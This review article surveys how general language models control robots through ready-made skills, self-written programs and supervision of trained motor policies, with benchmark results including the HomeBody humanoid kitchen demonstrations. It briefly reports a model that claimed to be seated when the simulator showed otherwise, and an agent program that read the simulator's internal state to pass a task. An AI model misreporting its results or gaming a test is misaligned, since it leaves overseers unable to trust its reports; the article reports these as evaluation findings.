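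Reading the map was also difficult. When the software limited each journey to four metres, models tended to choose points on a straight line to the kitchen, ignoring walls. Claude Opus 4.1 completed this task in three of five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because failed journeys sometimes left the robot around the corner. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for reasoning about robots, scored only 27 percent. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is not quite fair, since Gemini ER 1.5 may have started from a smaller model.

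These scores are from 2025 models, and newer models have probably overcome at least some of the spatial weakness. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* has models draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs, with random drawings scoring 0 and perfect ones scoring 1. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, level with people. This task does not involve waiting for anyone, however, so it doesn't show whether newer models would still leave too early.

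### What ready-made skills leave untested

A good plan made from images is evidence against the prediction that a general model cannot connect words to the things in front of it. The ALFRED result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search function may have recognised some of the objects for the model. Because the skills were supplied, none of these results is evidence about whether the model can produce usable distances and angles.

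Choosing the right skill does not guarantee the intended effect either. Huang, Zhao and colleagues included eight tasks in which a simulated body had to sit down, and all ten models failed all eight. In one, Gemini 4 Argon approached a couch, issued the "sit" command, reported that it was seated and stopped, but the simulator's check found that it was not. The steps were in the right order, but the model took issuing the command as proof that it had worked.

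A model may also know what to do when a situation is described in text but fail when it must interpret the scene itself. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always responded well to written descriptions, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so failure rates would be lower in ordinary use.

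Wang and colleagues studied models that have to produce the movements themselves. They divided tasks into stages, such as opening the fridge and putting the tomato inside, and found that failures usually came at the first stage. Forgetting a later step therefore does not seem to be the main problem for these models.

Ready-made skills can also limit a capable model. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports small tests on a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 25 percent of the time on a simple test when it chose among predefined motions from their text descriptions, but 90 percent of the time on a harder test when it controlled the movements from camera images.

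## The Stanford and Caltech humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen

Ready-made skills are more attractive on a walking robot, which can fall over while a language model is still choosing its next move. For *HomeBody* (2026), Huh, Gu and colleagues at Stanford and Caltech gave GPT-6 Astra a small set of skills for a Unitree G1 humanoid and had it do chores in a real kitchen that was new to the system. They published their videos in September 2026. OpenAI had released the model on 3 September, according to Williams.

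On many humanoids, the slow planner and the fast VLA sit above a third layer, a whole-body controller that carries out the commands while keeping the robot balanced. Huh and colleagues wanted to know whether the VLA is still necessary when the vision-language model is as capable as GPT-6 Astra. They replaced the VLA with a library of skills, much as in SayCan, except that GPT-6 Astra also receives the camera images, picks out the targets in them and is notified of failures.

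### Exploring and rebuilding the room

The robot's first instruction was "You are a kitchen robot, please explore the space!" GPT-6 Astra chose the waypoints (the places to walk to and look from) but did not control the legs. It chose them without knowing what anyone would later ask for.

During the tour, the system recorded wide-angle iPhone video, images from a stereo depth camera, the positions of the robot's joints, and laser scans. Software combined the scans into a map while working out where the robot was on it, a technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM).

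GPT-6 Astra then used the recordings to build a copy of the kitchen in the simulator Isaac Sim, and HomeBody uses the copy as a map. *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, is the most detailed technical account of the system. It reports that with only video shot by a person, the room's size had to be guessed from how things looked, and that adding the robot's laser measurements fixed the layout and scale. Another Chinese outlet's report, Zhidongxi's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统* (2026), calls the result effective but rough in some details.

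To use the copy, the robot has to know where it is standing in it. The software lines up the laser map with the reconstruction using an algorithm named iterative closest point. It pairs each laser point pᵢ with the nearest point qᵢ in the reconstruction, then finds the rotation R and shift t that minimise

Σᵢ ‖Rpᵢ + t − qᵢ‖².

It pairs the points again after the move and repeats until the fit stops improving. Every position in the real kitchen then has a matching position in the copy.

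The robot's memory consists of keyframes, which are camera views stored with the robot's position at the time. GPT-6 Astra is good at recognising which view matters for a request, such as one with a bottle in the corner, but the robot needs the recorded position to work out where to walk. In Leiphone's example, the navigation software needs a target position, 4.2 metres ahead and 1.1 metres to the left.

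In describing the demonstrations, Huh and colleagues give no measurement of how well this memory works, but a similar system gives some idea of what to expect. In *EmbodiedBrain*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a vision-language model save views and mark places on an overhead map. They tested it on GOAT-Bench, where a simulated robot looks for a series of things in the same building but doesn't have to pick them up. In one run, the model noted a piano while searching for a dresser and later went back to the piano. With Qwen3.8-27B, the system reached 66.5 percent of its goals, compared with 62.4 percent for the best earlier method listed.

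### What the model chooses and what the skills do

GPT-6 Astra acts by naming a skill and filling in its arguments. The table combines Huh and colleagues' descriptions of the skills with Leiphone's account of the arguments.

| Skill | What GPT-6 Astra supplies | What the skill does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | A destination on the map and a point to face | Plans a route and walks it |
| Pick | A point in the current camera image and a choice of hand | Works out the object's shape and distance, then grasps and lifts it |
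| Place | A release point in three dimensions and the hand to use | Moves the object there and lets go |
| Open drawer | The drawer to open | Lines up with the handle, hooks it and walks backwards |
| Pick from drawer | The object to take | Reaches in and lifts the object clear of the edge |

Of the robot's skills, Pick needs the least information from the model and does the most itself. GPT-6 Astra gives two numbers between 0 and 1000 that mark a spot in the image, for example on a carton. A segmentation network finds the outline of the object at that spot. Another network measures the carton's distance, Z, by comparing the images from the depth camera's two lenses. It uses the relation Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and d is how far the carton shifts between the two images. Without this skill, a general model would have to estimate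 the distance.

The software computes the carton's position and shape from the outline and the depth, and uses geometry to calculate a grasp. It plans a smooth path for the arm and solves the inverse kinematics at points along the path. It also checks the whole volume the arm will sweep through, because the arm could knock over a glass on its way to a safe final position.

The plan can still go wrong because the robot's body and head camera move as it reaches. An error of a few centimetres is enough to make the hand miss. The skill therefore tracks the carton from frame to frame and keeps correcting the hand's approach, a method called visual servoing.

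The robot opens a drawer by hooking the handle and stepping back. If it pulled with its arm alone, it would soon run out of reach or lose its balance.

### The controller underneath

One published account, from Leiphone, identifies the whole-body controller as AMO, citing HomeBody's code repository. Li, Cheng and colleagues developed AMO at the University of California, San Diego, and tested it on a G1 (*AMO*, 2025). It is a policy trained in two stages.

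Li and colleagues first paired recorded human arm movements with random commands for the torso's angle and height. For each combination, an optimiser calculated leg and waist positions that would keep the robot balanced with both feet on the ground. They then trained a small network on these examples to suggest a lower-body posture for any upper-body command.

Next, reinforcement learning in simulation trained a "teacher" policy to follow those postures and walk at a commanded speed. The teacher used information that a real robot lacks, such as its exact height and speed. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher using only the robot's own sensors and a history of the last 25 time steps. The student sets targets for 15 joints, 12 in the legs and three in the waist. In simulated tests with the robot standing, the posture network cut the error in following height commands by 87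 percent.

This controller lets the robot keep its balance without waiting for GPT-6 Astra, which takes seconds to answer. Slow answers still cause pauses between skills. AMO updates 50 times a second, and the arms and hands receive commands 250 times a second. A laptop with an RTX 4090 graphics chip runs the perception and motion planning, while GPT-6 Astra runs remotely.

### How it recovers from mistakes

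HomeBody corrects errors at three levels. Visual servoing corrects small drifts while the hand is moving. If the hand closes on nothing, the pick skill can try another grasp or move the robot to a better spot and plan again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If they all fail, the skill reports the reason to GPT-6 Astra, which can reposition the robot, choose another target or change the order of the work.

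Retries matter because a chore needs many skills in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that tidying five objects takes 20 calls and each call works 95 percent of the time. The robot would finish without a failure about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). If it could retry each failed call once with the same odds, each call would succeed 99.75 percent of the time, and the robot would finish about 95 percent of the time. Real retries often help less because whatever spoiled the first grasp may spoil the next one too.

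### Coffee bags and spoiled cartons

In one demonstration, someone asked the robot to put all the coffee bags "in the middle" and throw away the milk and orange juice cartons that had gone bad. GPT-6 Astra had to find these objects in the images, decide where the middle was and choose what order to work in. The robot made repeated trips across the room, gathering the bags on the kitchen island and throwing away the cartons.

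The robot moves each object in roughly the same sequence. GPT-6 Astra chooses a destination, and the `navigate` skill walks the robot there. The model then points at a bag, and `pick` lifts it. Next, the model chooses the island and a release point, and the skills carry the bag over and put it down. To throw a carton away, the model presumably calls `place` with the release point over a bin. The model also has to keep track of what it has already moved, because the view changes with every trip.

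The demonstration is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra can judge whether milk has gone bad. Huh and colleagues write that the robot discarded "the specified cartons", so it may not have had to tell good ones from bad. Zhidongxi also noticed that the robot did no rummaging, which real tidying often requires, and that the job took a long time.

### Medicine in a drawer

The second request was vaguer. A person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to get it and also throw out the bad carton. The medicine was out of view, and the person did not mention a drawer.

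GPT-6 Astra used the stored keyframes to work out which drawer to go to. The robot walked there, hooked the handle with its right hand and stepped back to open it. The model then selected the medicine, and the robot lifted it out using the skill for picking from drawers. The robot handed the medicine to the person, probably using the "place" skill, since the library lists no separate handover skill. It then discarded the carton with its left hand. Choosing between hands let the robot reach targets on both sides of its body.

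It matters how GPT-6 Astra connected the medicine with this drawer, because a closed drawer hides its contents. Huh and colleagues call the medicine a "remembered object", which suggests that the robot saw it there while exploring. If the model instead guessed that medicine would be in that drawer, the demonstration is better evidence of common sense than of memory.

### No training for this kitchen

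Huh and colleagues say that the system needed no "environment-specific training data or additional policy learning". The claim is reasonable but narrower than it might seem.

Nobody retrained a network on this kitchen, but the robot needed a great deal of data from it, including a tour, a laser map and a reconstruction. By the time someone asked for the medicine, the kitchen was no longer unfamiliar. Building this copy of the kitchen takes time and costs money in model calls. The stored keyframes can also go out of date, so the robot may go to the wrong drawer if someone moves the medicine after the tour.

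The word "additional" matters in the other half of the claim, because AMO is a trained motor policy, and the networks that outline objects and estimate depth also needed training. Unlike a VLA, AMO does not process images or interpret instructions, and its makers did not train it on household chores. HomeBody therefore shows a robot doing housework without a learned policy that connects the request to the movements, though the movements themselves still depend on learning. Grasping relies on geometry that engineers programmed by hand, so it needed no demonstrations.

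The division of labour also determines which of the sceptics' predictions the demonstrations can test. GPT-6 Astra had to point at the carton in the image, which is evidence against the prediction that it cannot connect words to objects. As in the earlier tests of ready-made skills, a successful grasp is no evidence that the model can judge distances. Place requires more spatial judgement, because its input is a position in space, but a bag can land several centimetres off on a counter and still count as a success. Li and colleagues had already tested AMO on a G1, so the robot's body was not new to every part of the system.

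Relying on skills also limits what the robot can do. GPT-6 Astra can use the five skills in any order, but it cannot wipe a table until someone adds a controller for wiping. Leiphone lists physical limits as well, including arm reach, hand motors that heat up during long jobs, and hardware durability.

### How much two videos can establish

Huh and colleagues do not give a success rate, a number of attempts or a comparison with a VLA on the same chores in their account of the demonstrations, and neither do the reports by Leiphone and Zhidongxi. The project page also shows a simulated robot tidying the reconstructed kitchen, but its makers label that replay illustrative.

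The videos make the robot look faster than it is. Huh and colleagues label four of the five skill clips as running at 1.25 times real speed. The fifth, in which the robot takes something from a drawer, runs at 14 times real speed and then at four times. The researchers give no speed for the two full demonstrations, but Zhidongxi describes the medicine video as heavily sped up. Because the drawer clip shows a single skill, it suggests that waiting for GPT-6 Astra between skills is not the only cause of delay.

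Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a robot video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid difficulties. There is no evidence that Huh and colleagues selected their videos this way, but the number of attempts still matters. If a robot finished a chore one time in ten, a team that tried ten times would have a 65 percent chance of filming at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Even if both videos show first attempts, a robot with a 22 percent success rate would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding both times.

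The videos show that a general model controlling a real robot can explore a room, use what it recorded to find something out of view, and combine walking with grasping to finish a chore, all without a VLA. One success is enough to show that this is possible, but not how often it works, whether it would work in another kitchen, or how much the reconstruction contributed compared with the keyframes alone.

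Other groups have published success rates of the kind that would help here. *Memory before Goal* (2026) tested a different memory system on a real G1, with ten attempts at each of six tasks. It reports 53 successes in 60 attempts, against 22 for an existing policy, though the robot had learned from 90 demonstrations. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the company Figure AI tested its robot in 30 unfamiliar homes and reported that the robot completed 56 percent of whole tasks, counting any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure.

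Tests on a simulated G1 also suggest that HomeBody relies heavily on its grasping skills. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general models controlled the robot through code and notes they had written during practice. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, but in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

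## Writing programs that move the robot

A model that writes its own programs has more freedom than one limited to HomeBody's five skills, because it can combine a few basic functions into a routine that nobody wrote for it. The result is less impressive when those functions already do more of the job.

### From an instruction to code

The harness gives the model an instruction and a list of functions with a description of each. Some functions return camera and sensor data, and others move the arm. The model replies with a program, usually in Python, and the harness runs it.

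The invented program below puts a plate on a stove. Its functions resemble those in *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long robot tasks. Distances are in metres, and each position has three numbers: forward, sideways and up.

```
 1  burner = locate("front burner")
 2  plate = locate("plate")
 3  to_rim = array([0, plate.width / 2, 0])
 4  up = array([0, 0, 0.15])
 5  for attempt in range(3):
 6      open_gripper()
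 7      move_to(plate.center + to_rim + up)
 8      move_to(plate.center + to_rim)
 9      close_gripper()
10      if gripper_gap() > 0.002:
11          move_to(plate.center + to_rim + up)
12          move_to(burner.center + to_rim + up)
13          move_to(burner.center + to_rim + up / 10)
14          open_gripper()
15          break
16      plate = locate("plate")
```

Lines 1 and 2 use vision software to find the burner and the plate. Line 3 calculates the distance from the plate's centre to its rim, because the gripper is too narrow to hold the plate across the middle. Line 4 defines a lift of 15 centimetres, and line 5 allows three attempts. In lines 6 to 9, the gripper opens, moves to a point above the rim, descends and closes.

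Line 10 checks whether the fingers are still more than two millimetres apart, which would suggest that they are holding something. If so, lines 11 to 13 lift the plate, carry it across and lower it to just above the burner. These lines also use the rim offset, so that the plate's centre ends up over the burner. Line 14 releases the plate and line 15 ends the loop. If the fingers closed completely, line 16 looks for the plate again before the next attempt.

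The model worked out where to grip, how to centre the plate and what to do after a miss. But `locate` supplied the distances, which are hard to judge from an image, and `move_to` handled the inverse kinematics. Other functions do even more. *LADDER* includes `pick_and_place`, which would reduce this program to one line. The prompt in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) gives the example of putting a banana in a frying pan, and a ready-made function returns where the banana should go.

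The program also leaves the gripper above the plate after a missed grasp, so the gripper may block the camera's view when line 16 runs. A model that writes the code once and gets no feedback from running it cannot detect this flaw.

### Programs written in advance

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues at Google, 2022) showed that a language model trained to write code could also write robot programs. The prompt listed the available functions and gave a few instructions with matching code. The model then wrote code for new instructions.

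Writing programs removed the need for a separate skill for every step. To move a Coke can "a bit to the right", a planner like SayCan needs a skill for doing exactly that. In Liang and colleagues' example, the program reads the gripper's position and adds 0.1 to one coordinate. Programs can also contain loops, for example to keep moving sideways until a detector finds an apple. If a program calls a function that does not exist, the model can write that function too.

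The programs still relied heavily on the supplied functions. In the tabletop examples, the model had to turn "a bit" into a specific distance, but it didn't have to work out how to grip a block, because a routine called `put_first_on_second` picked up one object and put it on another.

Two later methods from Stanford gave the model more influence over the movement itself. In VoxPoser (2023), the model's code builds a 3D map by dividing the space around the robot into small cubes and giving each one a value. If someone wants the plate on the stove but wants the robot to avoid a nearby glass, the code gives low values to the cubes near the stove and high values to those near the glass. A planner then finds a path with a low total value. Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, report a success rate of 70 to 90 percent for VoxPoser on real-world tasks,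 but note that it needed prompts written for each environment.

ReKep (2024) uses points on objects, such as a teapot's spout and the centre of a cup's opening. The model writes constraints on how these points should relate to one another. If s is the spout's position and c is the centre of the cup's opening, a constraint for pouring might be

‖s − c − (0, 0, 0.05)‖ ≤ 0.01.

One constraint keeps the teapot's spout within one centimetre of a point five centimetres above the cup. Another could keep the teapot level as it moves there. A solver then searches for arm movements that satisfy the constraints. The model doesn't choose the path, but it has to work out the positions and angles needed for pouring, which a ready-made `pour` skill would already include.

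### Running the program and repairing it

A coding agent is a language model in a harness that lets it write a program, run it and read the output. If the program crashes or the gripper closes on nothing, the model receives the error message or a new image and can rewrite the faulty part. In an example from *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot failed to lift a red cube. The model's next program moved the arm out of the way before looking for the cube again. The same change would also fix the plate program.

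Tsui and colleagues tested whether an unmodified agent made for software work could write programs that move a robot. They connected Claude Opus 4.5 to simulated robots through Anthropic's standard agent software. One task, putting a black bowl on a cabinet, took five attempts. The first program failed to lift the bowl, and the position readings showed that the bowl had moved nearly five centimetres before the gripper closed. The model inferred that the gripper was pushing the bowl, wrote a script to compare the positions of the fingertips and the bowl's rim, and made the gripper come straight down instead.

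The agent solved 84.9 percent of 120 tasks in the LIBERO benchmark and 96 percent of 50 tasks in MetaWorld. Tsui and colleagues counted two MetaWorld successes as failures because one program read the simulator's internal state and the other found its answer by exhaustive search.

These scores measure how often the agent eventually found a working program, so they are not comparable to a robot's success rate in a kitchen. The agent received exact object positions instead of camera images, and a signal from the simulator when it had succeeded. It could also reset the scene and try again any number of times, which is not possible in a real kitchen. When the researchers limited it to ten attempts per task, the LIBERO score was 70.6 percent. The bowl example is still evidence against the prediction that a general model cannot correct itself from physical feedback, although the feedback here was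 unusually precise.

### Taking the functions away

Fu and colleagues measured how much programs depend on the supplied functions. They tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to another. In the easiest condition, the models had high-level functions and exact object positions. The researchers then replaced the exact positions with camera data. Next, they replaced the high-level functions with the parts those functions are built from. Instead of calling one function to get a grasp, a model now had to outline the object, generate possible grasps, convert them to the robot's coordinates and solve for the joint angles. Finally, the researchers removed the examples of how to use each function.

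Average success fell at every step. In the hardest condition, the best models averaged just over 30 percent, 56 percentage points below programs written by people, according to the project's web page, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*. Success fell most for weaker models, partly because their code often failed to run.

The comparison with human programmers put the models at a disadvantage. The programmers were seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of experience in programming robots. They could run and debug their code, and spent two to three weeks on each of the hardest tasks, while the models had only one try.

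When the models could also revise their code, they recovered much of the loss. Gemini 3 Pro did better with basic functions and several rounds of feedback than with high-level functions and a single try. Adding camera images to the text output made the models less successful. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because the models had seldom trained on code and images of physical tasks together. Adding a written description of what had changed in the scene made the models more successful.

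The full system, CaP-Agent0, combined drafts from three models and reused nine helper functions taken from earlier successful programs. It averaged 68 percent success with basic functions, but results varied widely by task. It succeeded at least 97 percent of the time at lifting a cube, stacking cubes and wiping up a spill, 20 percent of the time at passing an object between arms, and never at inserting a peg.

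Programs also handle changed instructions better than some VLAs. When the researchers changed the object named in the instruction for household tasks, for example from a moka pot to a frying pan, three VLAs succeeded at most 1 percent of the time. CaP-Agent0 also did poorly, but it averaged 14 to 18 percent.

A supplied function can also limit a model. Even Fu and colleagues' basic functions included a trained network that proposes grasps. *MobiAgent* (2026) presents a rival system and compares it with CaP-X, whose robot reached a radio in all ten attempts but grasped it in only two. The paper attributes the failed grasps to the grasping function, the robot's only means of handling objects.

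### Seven commands on a real arm

*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin et al., 2026) removed almost all of this help and used real robots. The interface has seven commands: three report the robot's state or list the commands, one takes pictures, two move the arm and one operates the gripper. There is no object detector, grasp planner or `pick` function. The model does get depth measurements from a wrist camera, and the researchers had calibrated the cameras, so it can calculate distances instead of guessing them.

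GPT-6 Astra wrote the code for these calculations while it worked. In one run, it needed the position of a point visible to two cameras. A point in an image corresponds to a ray leaving the camera, so the two views give the rays t₁ + a·d₁ and t₂ + b·d₂, where t is a camera's position, d is a direction, and a and b are distances along the rays. The program finds the values of a and b that minimise

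‖(t₁ + a·d₁) − (t₂ + b·d₂)‖.

It takes the midpoint between the two closest points as the position, and a smaller gap between them means the views agree better. This is evidence against the prediction that a general model cannot produce usable distances, at least when the cameras are calibrated.

Jia and colleagues found that ordinary pick-and-place tasks were easy, so they chose harder ones. The times and costs below are averages for successful attempts.

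| Task | Successes | Time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit eight parts together in pairs | 8 of 10 | 37 min | $17 |
| Build a pyramid of blocks | 10 of 10 | 22 min | $12 |
| Build two towers | 10 of 10 | 21 min | $10 |
| Build a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28 min | $15 |
| Turn six dice to a chosen number | 10 of 10 | 38 min | $21 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 min | $8 |
| Fold a towel, one end after the other | 5 of 5 | 51 min | $24 |
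| Fold a towel, both ends at once | 3 of 5 | 21 min | $7 |

With so few attempts, the true success rates could be a good deal lower. But the assembly result is striking, because the tightest parts had only about 0.7 millimetres of clearance on each side. Neither CaP-Agent0 nor the agent that Tsui and colleagues tested ever inserted a peg, and GPT-6 Astra itself could not insert a plug in another study. The parts, sensors and software all differed between the studies, so it is hard to know which difference mattered most.

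Keeping the model involved throughout the task seems to have mattered a great deal. Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra with ASPIRE, a system that writes and debugs a program in advance and then runs it unchanged. ASPIRE's pyramid program worked in all 25 simulated trials but in only one of ten on the real robot. The successful real run took nine minutes and cost nothing in model calls.

In one assembly run, a tube fell over when the gripper released it. GPT-6 Astra picked it up again at a 15-degree tilt, set it upright and backed the gripper away to check that it stayed standing. A frozen program could have done this only if someone had foreseen the problem. The run took 49 minutes, 68 percent of which went to planning and reasoning. A faster version, which sends several commands at once and stops if one goes wrong, completed the same assembly in all five attempts, averaging under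 eight minutes.

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes another compromise, in which one agent writes and tests the tools in advance and another chooses among them during the task. Other groups are still reducing what they give the agent. Wang and colleagues' OpenRUA, for example, gives an ordinary coding agent little more than a terminal and the robot's documentation.

### Making coffee and pouring water

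Systems built for real kitchen work have usually supplied much more. ELLMER used a seven-jointed Kinova arm to make coffee and decorate a plate. Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues described it in *Enabling robots to follow abstract instructions and complete complex dynamic tasks* (2024; a version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). GPT-4 received a spoken request and an image of the scene, divided the job into steps, and wrote code for each by adapting examples from a library.

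The researchers had filled that library with examples of pouring, scooping powder, drawing, and opening doors with unknown mechanisms. The examples included feedback from the robot's force sensor. When the arm puts down a mug, a peak in the upward force shows that the mug has reached the table. Force readings also let the robot estimate how much water it has poured, with an error of about 5 grams per 100 grams when it pours slowly. The arm decorated the plate by tracing the outline of a silhouette produced by an image generator, using force feedback to keep the pen's pressure even.

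GPT-4 had to identify the steps in making coffee and adapt suitable code for each, but it did not have to discover how to pour or how to tell when a mug has been set down safely. ELLMER is therefore better evidence that a model can plan and adapt code than that it can work out how a robot should move.

*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4 to control a UFactory 850 arm, but does not let it write free-form code. Claude receives a written list of detected objects and identifies which container to pour from and which to pour into. The sequence of picking up, moving, pouring and putting down is fixed.

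Software checks each command before the arm moves. It rejects commands with missing values, excessive tilt angles or objects that are not in the scene. A motion planner then works out the movement, and the software tests whether the arm can reach every point without hitting anything.

The robot poured water, coffee beans and solid objects such as eggs. It succeeded in 80 percent of attempts at the simplest task and 60 percent in a cluttered scene, with an average of 72.5 percent over four tasks. A hand-written script using the same movements succeeded in 90 percent of attempts at the simplest task, a difference of one attempt, but only 10 percent in the cluttered scene. When Claude had to choose the order of the steps itself instead of following a fixed order, the average fell to 47.5 percent. When the researchers kept the fixed order but switched off automatic retries, it fell to 25 percent.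 Claude helped with the harder scenes, but the system's reliability came largely from engineering such as the fixed order and the retries.

To have the robot put fruit in a bowl, Hong and colleagues had to add a new command and a matching movement template. The robot then succeeded in nine of ten attempts. In the failed attempt, the vision software misjudged an object's position near the edge of the camera's view, and the arm hit something as it reached for the fruit. The safety check could not prevent the collision because it tests movements against a reconstruction of the scene, and the reconstruction was wrong.

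## Supervising a trained motor policy

Programs often fail at the moment of contact, when a gripper has to close on an awkward shape or fit one part into another. A trained motor policy has learned such movements, usually from demonstrations, but it may repeat them even when the instruction or the room's layout has changed. Pairing it with a general model should help if that model can detect when the policy is going wrong.

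In some harnesses, the general model only writes the policy's instruction, for example replacing "make tea" with "pick up the kettle", or decides how long the policy runs before the next check. It cannot review each movement the policy proposes.

### The same models with different controls

To measure how much the method of control matters, Berman and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same models several kinds of control over a range of robots. The simplest were simulated toys, such as a pendulum that has to stay upright. The others were a simulated Franka arm, a simulated G1 humanoid, and the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, which they used both in simulation and in their office.

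| Interface | What the general model supplies | What produces the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | An action at each step, such as a torque or a gripper movement | The robot's ordinary controller, if it has one |
| Programmatic control | A Python program | The running program |
| Policy control | High-level commands, or decisions about proposed movements | A trained motor policy |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward, a network design and a training schedule | A new network trained to those specifications |

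The ranking of the models changed with the interface. The researchers invented one toy task, a pinball-like game called TwinFlipper, so that it could not be in any model's training data. Only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a good network to play the game, although the model did relatively poorly through the other interfaces. On most toy tasks, models did better by writing a controller than by training one. Newer Claude models were rarely better than older ones on their first attempt, but they improved more on later attempts. This is evidence against the prediction that general models cannot correct themselves from physical feedback.

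Legged robots were much harder to control. Several models wrote programs that kept the Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds, but most did far worse when they set the motor forces themselves. No model got the G1 up from the floor.

When a trained policy handled the Go2's walking, the general model only had to send a speed and a turning rate, so the main difficulty was navigating rather than balancing. On eleven tasks, including mazes and finding the way back after all landmarks had disappeared, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 40. Models failed most often when they had to remember where the robot was or plan a long route. In the office, no model could steer the real Go2 around a loop of corridors. When the target table was reflected in a glass door, Grok 4.1 Fast drove the robot at the door until someone stopped it.

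### MolmoAct in the simulated kitchen

Berman and colleagues compared how well models did when they controlled the Franka arm directly and when they supervised a VLA called MolmoAct. They ran each model five times on each of 40 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Mythos Preview did best under direct control, with the 5.5 percent success rate mentioned earlier. All the models, even the older ones, succeeded far more often when supervising MolmoAct.

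That comparison overstates how well the general models did, because every one of them did worse than MolmoAct alone. *MolmoAct* (2025) reports an average of 86.6 percent on LIBERO without a supervisor, though the baseline in Anthropic's set-up may have differed. Older models interfered and lost most of the policy's performance, while the best supervisors preserved most of it. The improvement over direct control therefore came from MolmoAct's training on robot data, and the general model lowered performance on these tasks.

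To find out why, the researchers measured how often each model followed the policy:

follow rate = commands passed on unchanged / all commands.

A command counted as followed only if all seven of its numbers exactly matched MolmoAct's proposal, so a tiny adjustment counted the same as a complete replacement. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the highest follow rates on the 40 tasks. Mythos Preview was the best at direct control but completed fewer tasks than either, because it overrode MolmoAct when deferring would have worked.

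A model with a high follow rate may be recognising good proposals or accepting every proposal. To tell which, Berman and colleagues used three new tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. MolmoAct had failed all three in baseline trials, so a good supervisor should follow it less. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 did so, but GPT-5.4 and the earlier Claude models kept following it closely, which suggests that they had not been judging the proposals.

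Recognising a bad proposal was easier than finding a better movement. MolmoAct completed none of the new tasks, so a single success was enough to beat it. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 all did better than MolmoAct, but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of the tasks. Its confidence in its own judgement, which hurt it on the familiar tasks, may have helped here. These results are good evidence that a general model can help a failing policy, but with only 36 attempts per model at the new tasks, they give only a rough idea of how much.

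### A cursor and a compass

The same researchers gave the models extra information to find out what was holding them back. The most effective aid for the arm was a cursor, a small red X on the gripper camera's image. The model could move the X to find out what object was under it and how far away that point was. On a subset of ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 percent (3 of 50 attempts) to 32 percent (16 of 50). Every other model that tried it also improved greatly.

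Depth maps, which use colour to show the distance to every point in the image, made little difference, and neither did overlays that outlined and labelled each object. The depth maps contained the same distance that the cursor reported, but the models seem to have had trouble extracting the one number they needed from a picture. The cursor gave them that number directly. These models often misjudged distance from images but could act on a measurement, which supports a weak version of the prediction that general models cannot produce usable distances.

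For the Go2, the equivalent aid was a compass that gave the robot's heading in degrees. It improved navigation for every model and reasoning setting tested. Replacing the forward view with a camera behind and above the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points, but left the scores of Opus 4.6 and older models unchanged or slightly lower. A crosshair in the middle of the image made little difference on average and could cause errors. On the real Go2, Opus 4.6 treated a small bin as safely to the left of the crosshair, and the robot walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

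Better vision explains part of the progress between generations. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions from Gemini 3.1, older Claude models did better and newer ones slightly worse. The newer models were evidently using information in the images that the descriptions left out.

Extra reasoning before each action mostly did not help. It made no major difference to the Claude models when they controlled the arm, with or without MolmoAct, and it hurt newer models on the toy tasks. But GPT-5.4 benefited in the tests of low-level walking and balancing, and Mythos Preview's navigation score was 40 at a low reasoning setting and 54 at the highest. Long memory also mattered little, because the models corrected themselves mainly from the last few steps. When the researchers deleted everything except the first ten turns and the most recent six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 got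 significantly worse at the LIBERO tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra and π0.5

The Galbot team paired the newer GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports results on several benchmarks, with and without the VLA.

For ten two-armed tasks from RoboDojo, π0.5 proposed 50 steps of movement at a time. GPT-6 Astra could run between one and 15 of them, or replace them with a correction of up to five steps, before receiving new images. π0.5 supplied 85.6 percent of the steps taken. This arrangement succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts (48 percent), while GPT-6 Astra controlling the robot directly succeeded in 13 (26 percent) from the same starting positions. The success rate for π0.5 alone, 15.67 percent, comes from published results that the team reweighted to match its mix of tasks.

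Supervision helped most with tasks that need coordinated movement. It raised success from 40 to 100 percent at folding clothes, and from zero to 60 percent at building a tower. But it lowered success from 100 to 60 percent at sorting objects into categories. The choice of tasks also favoured supervision over π0.5 alone, because six of the ten came from the group where π0.5 had the lowest published success rates.

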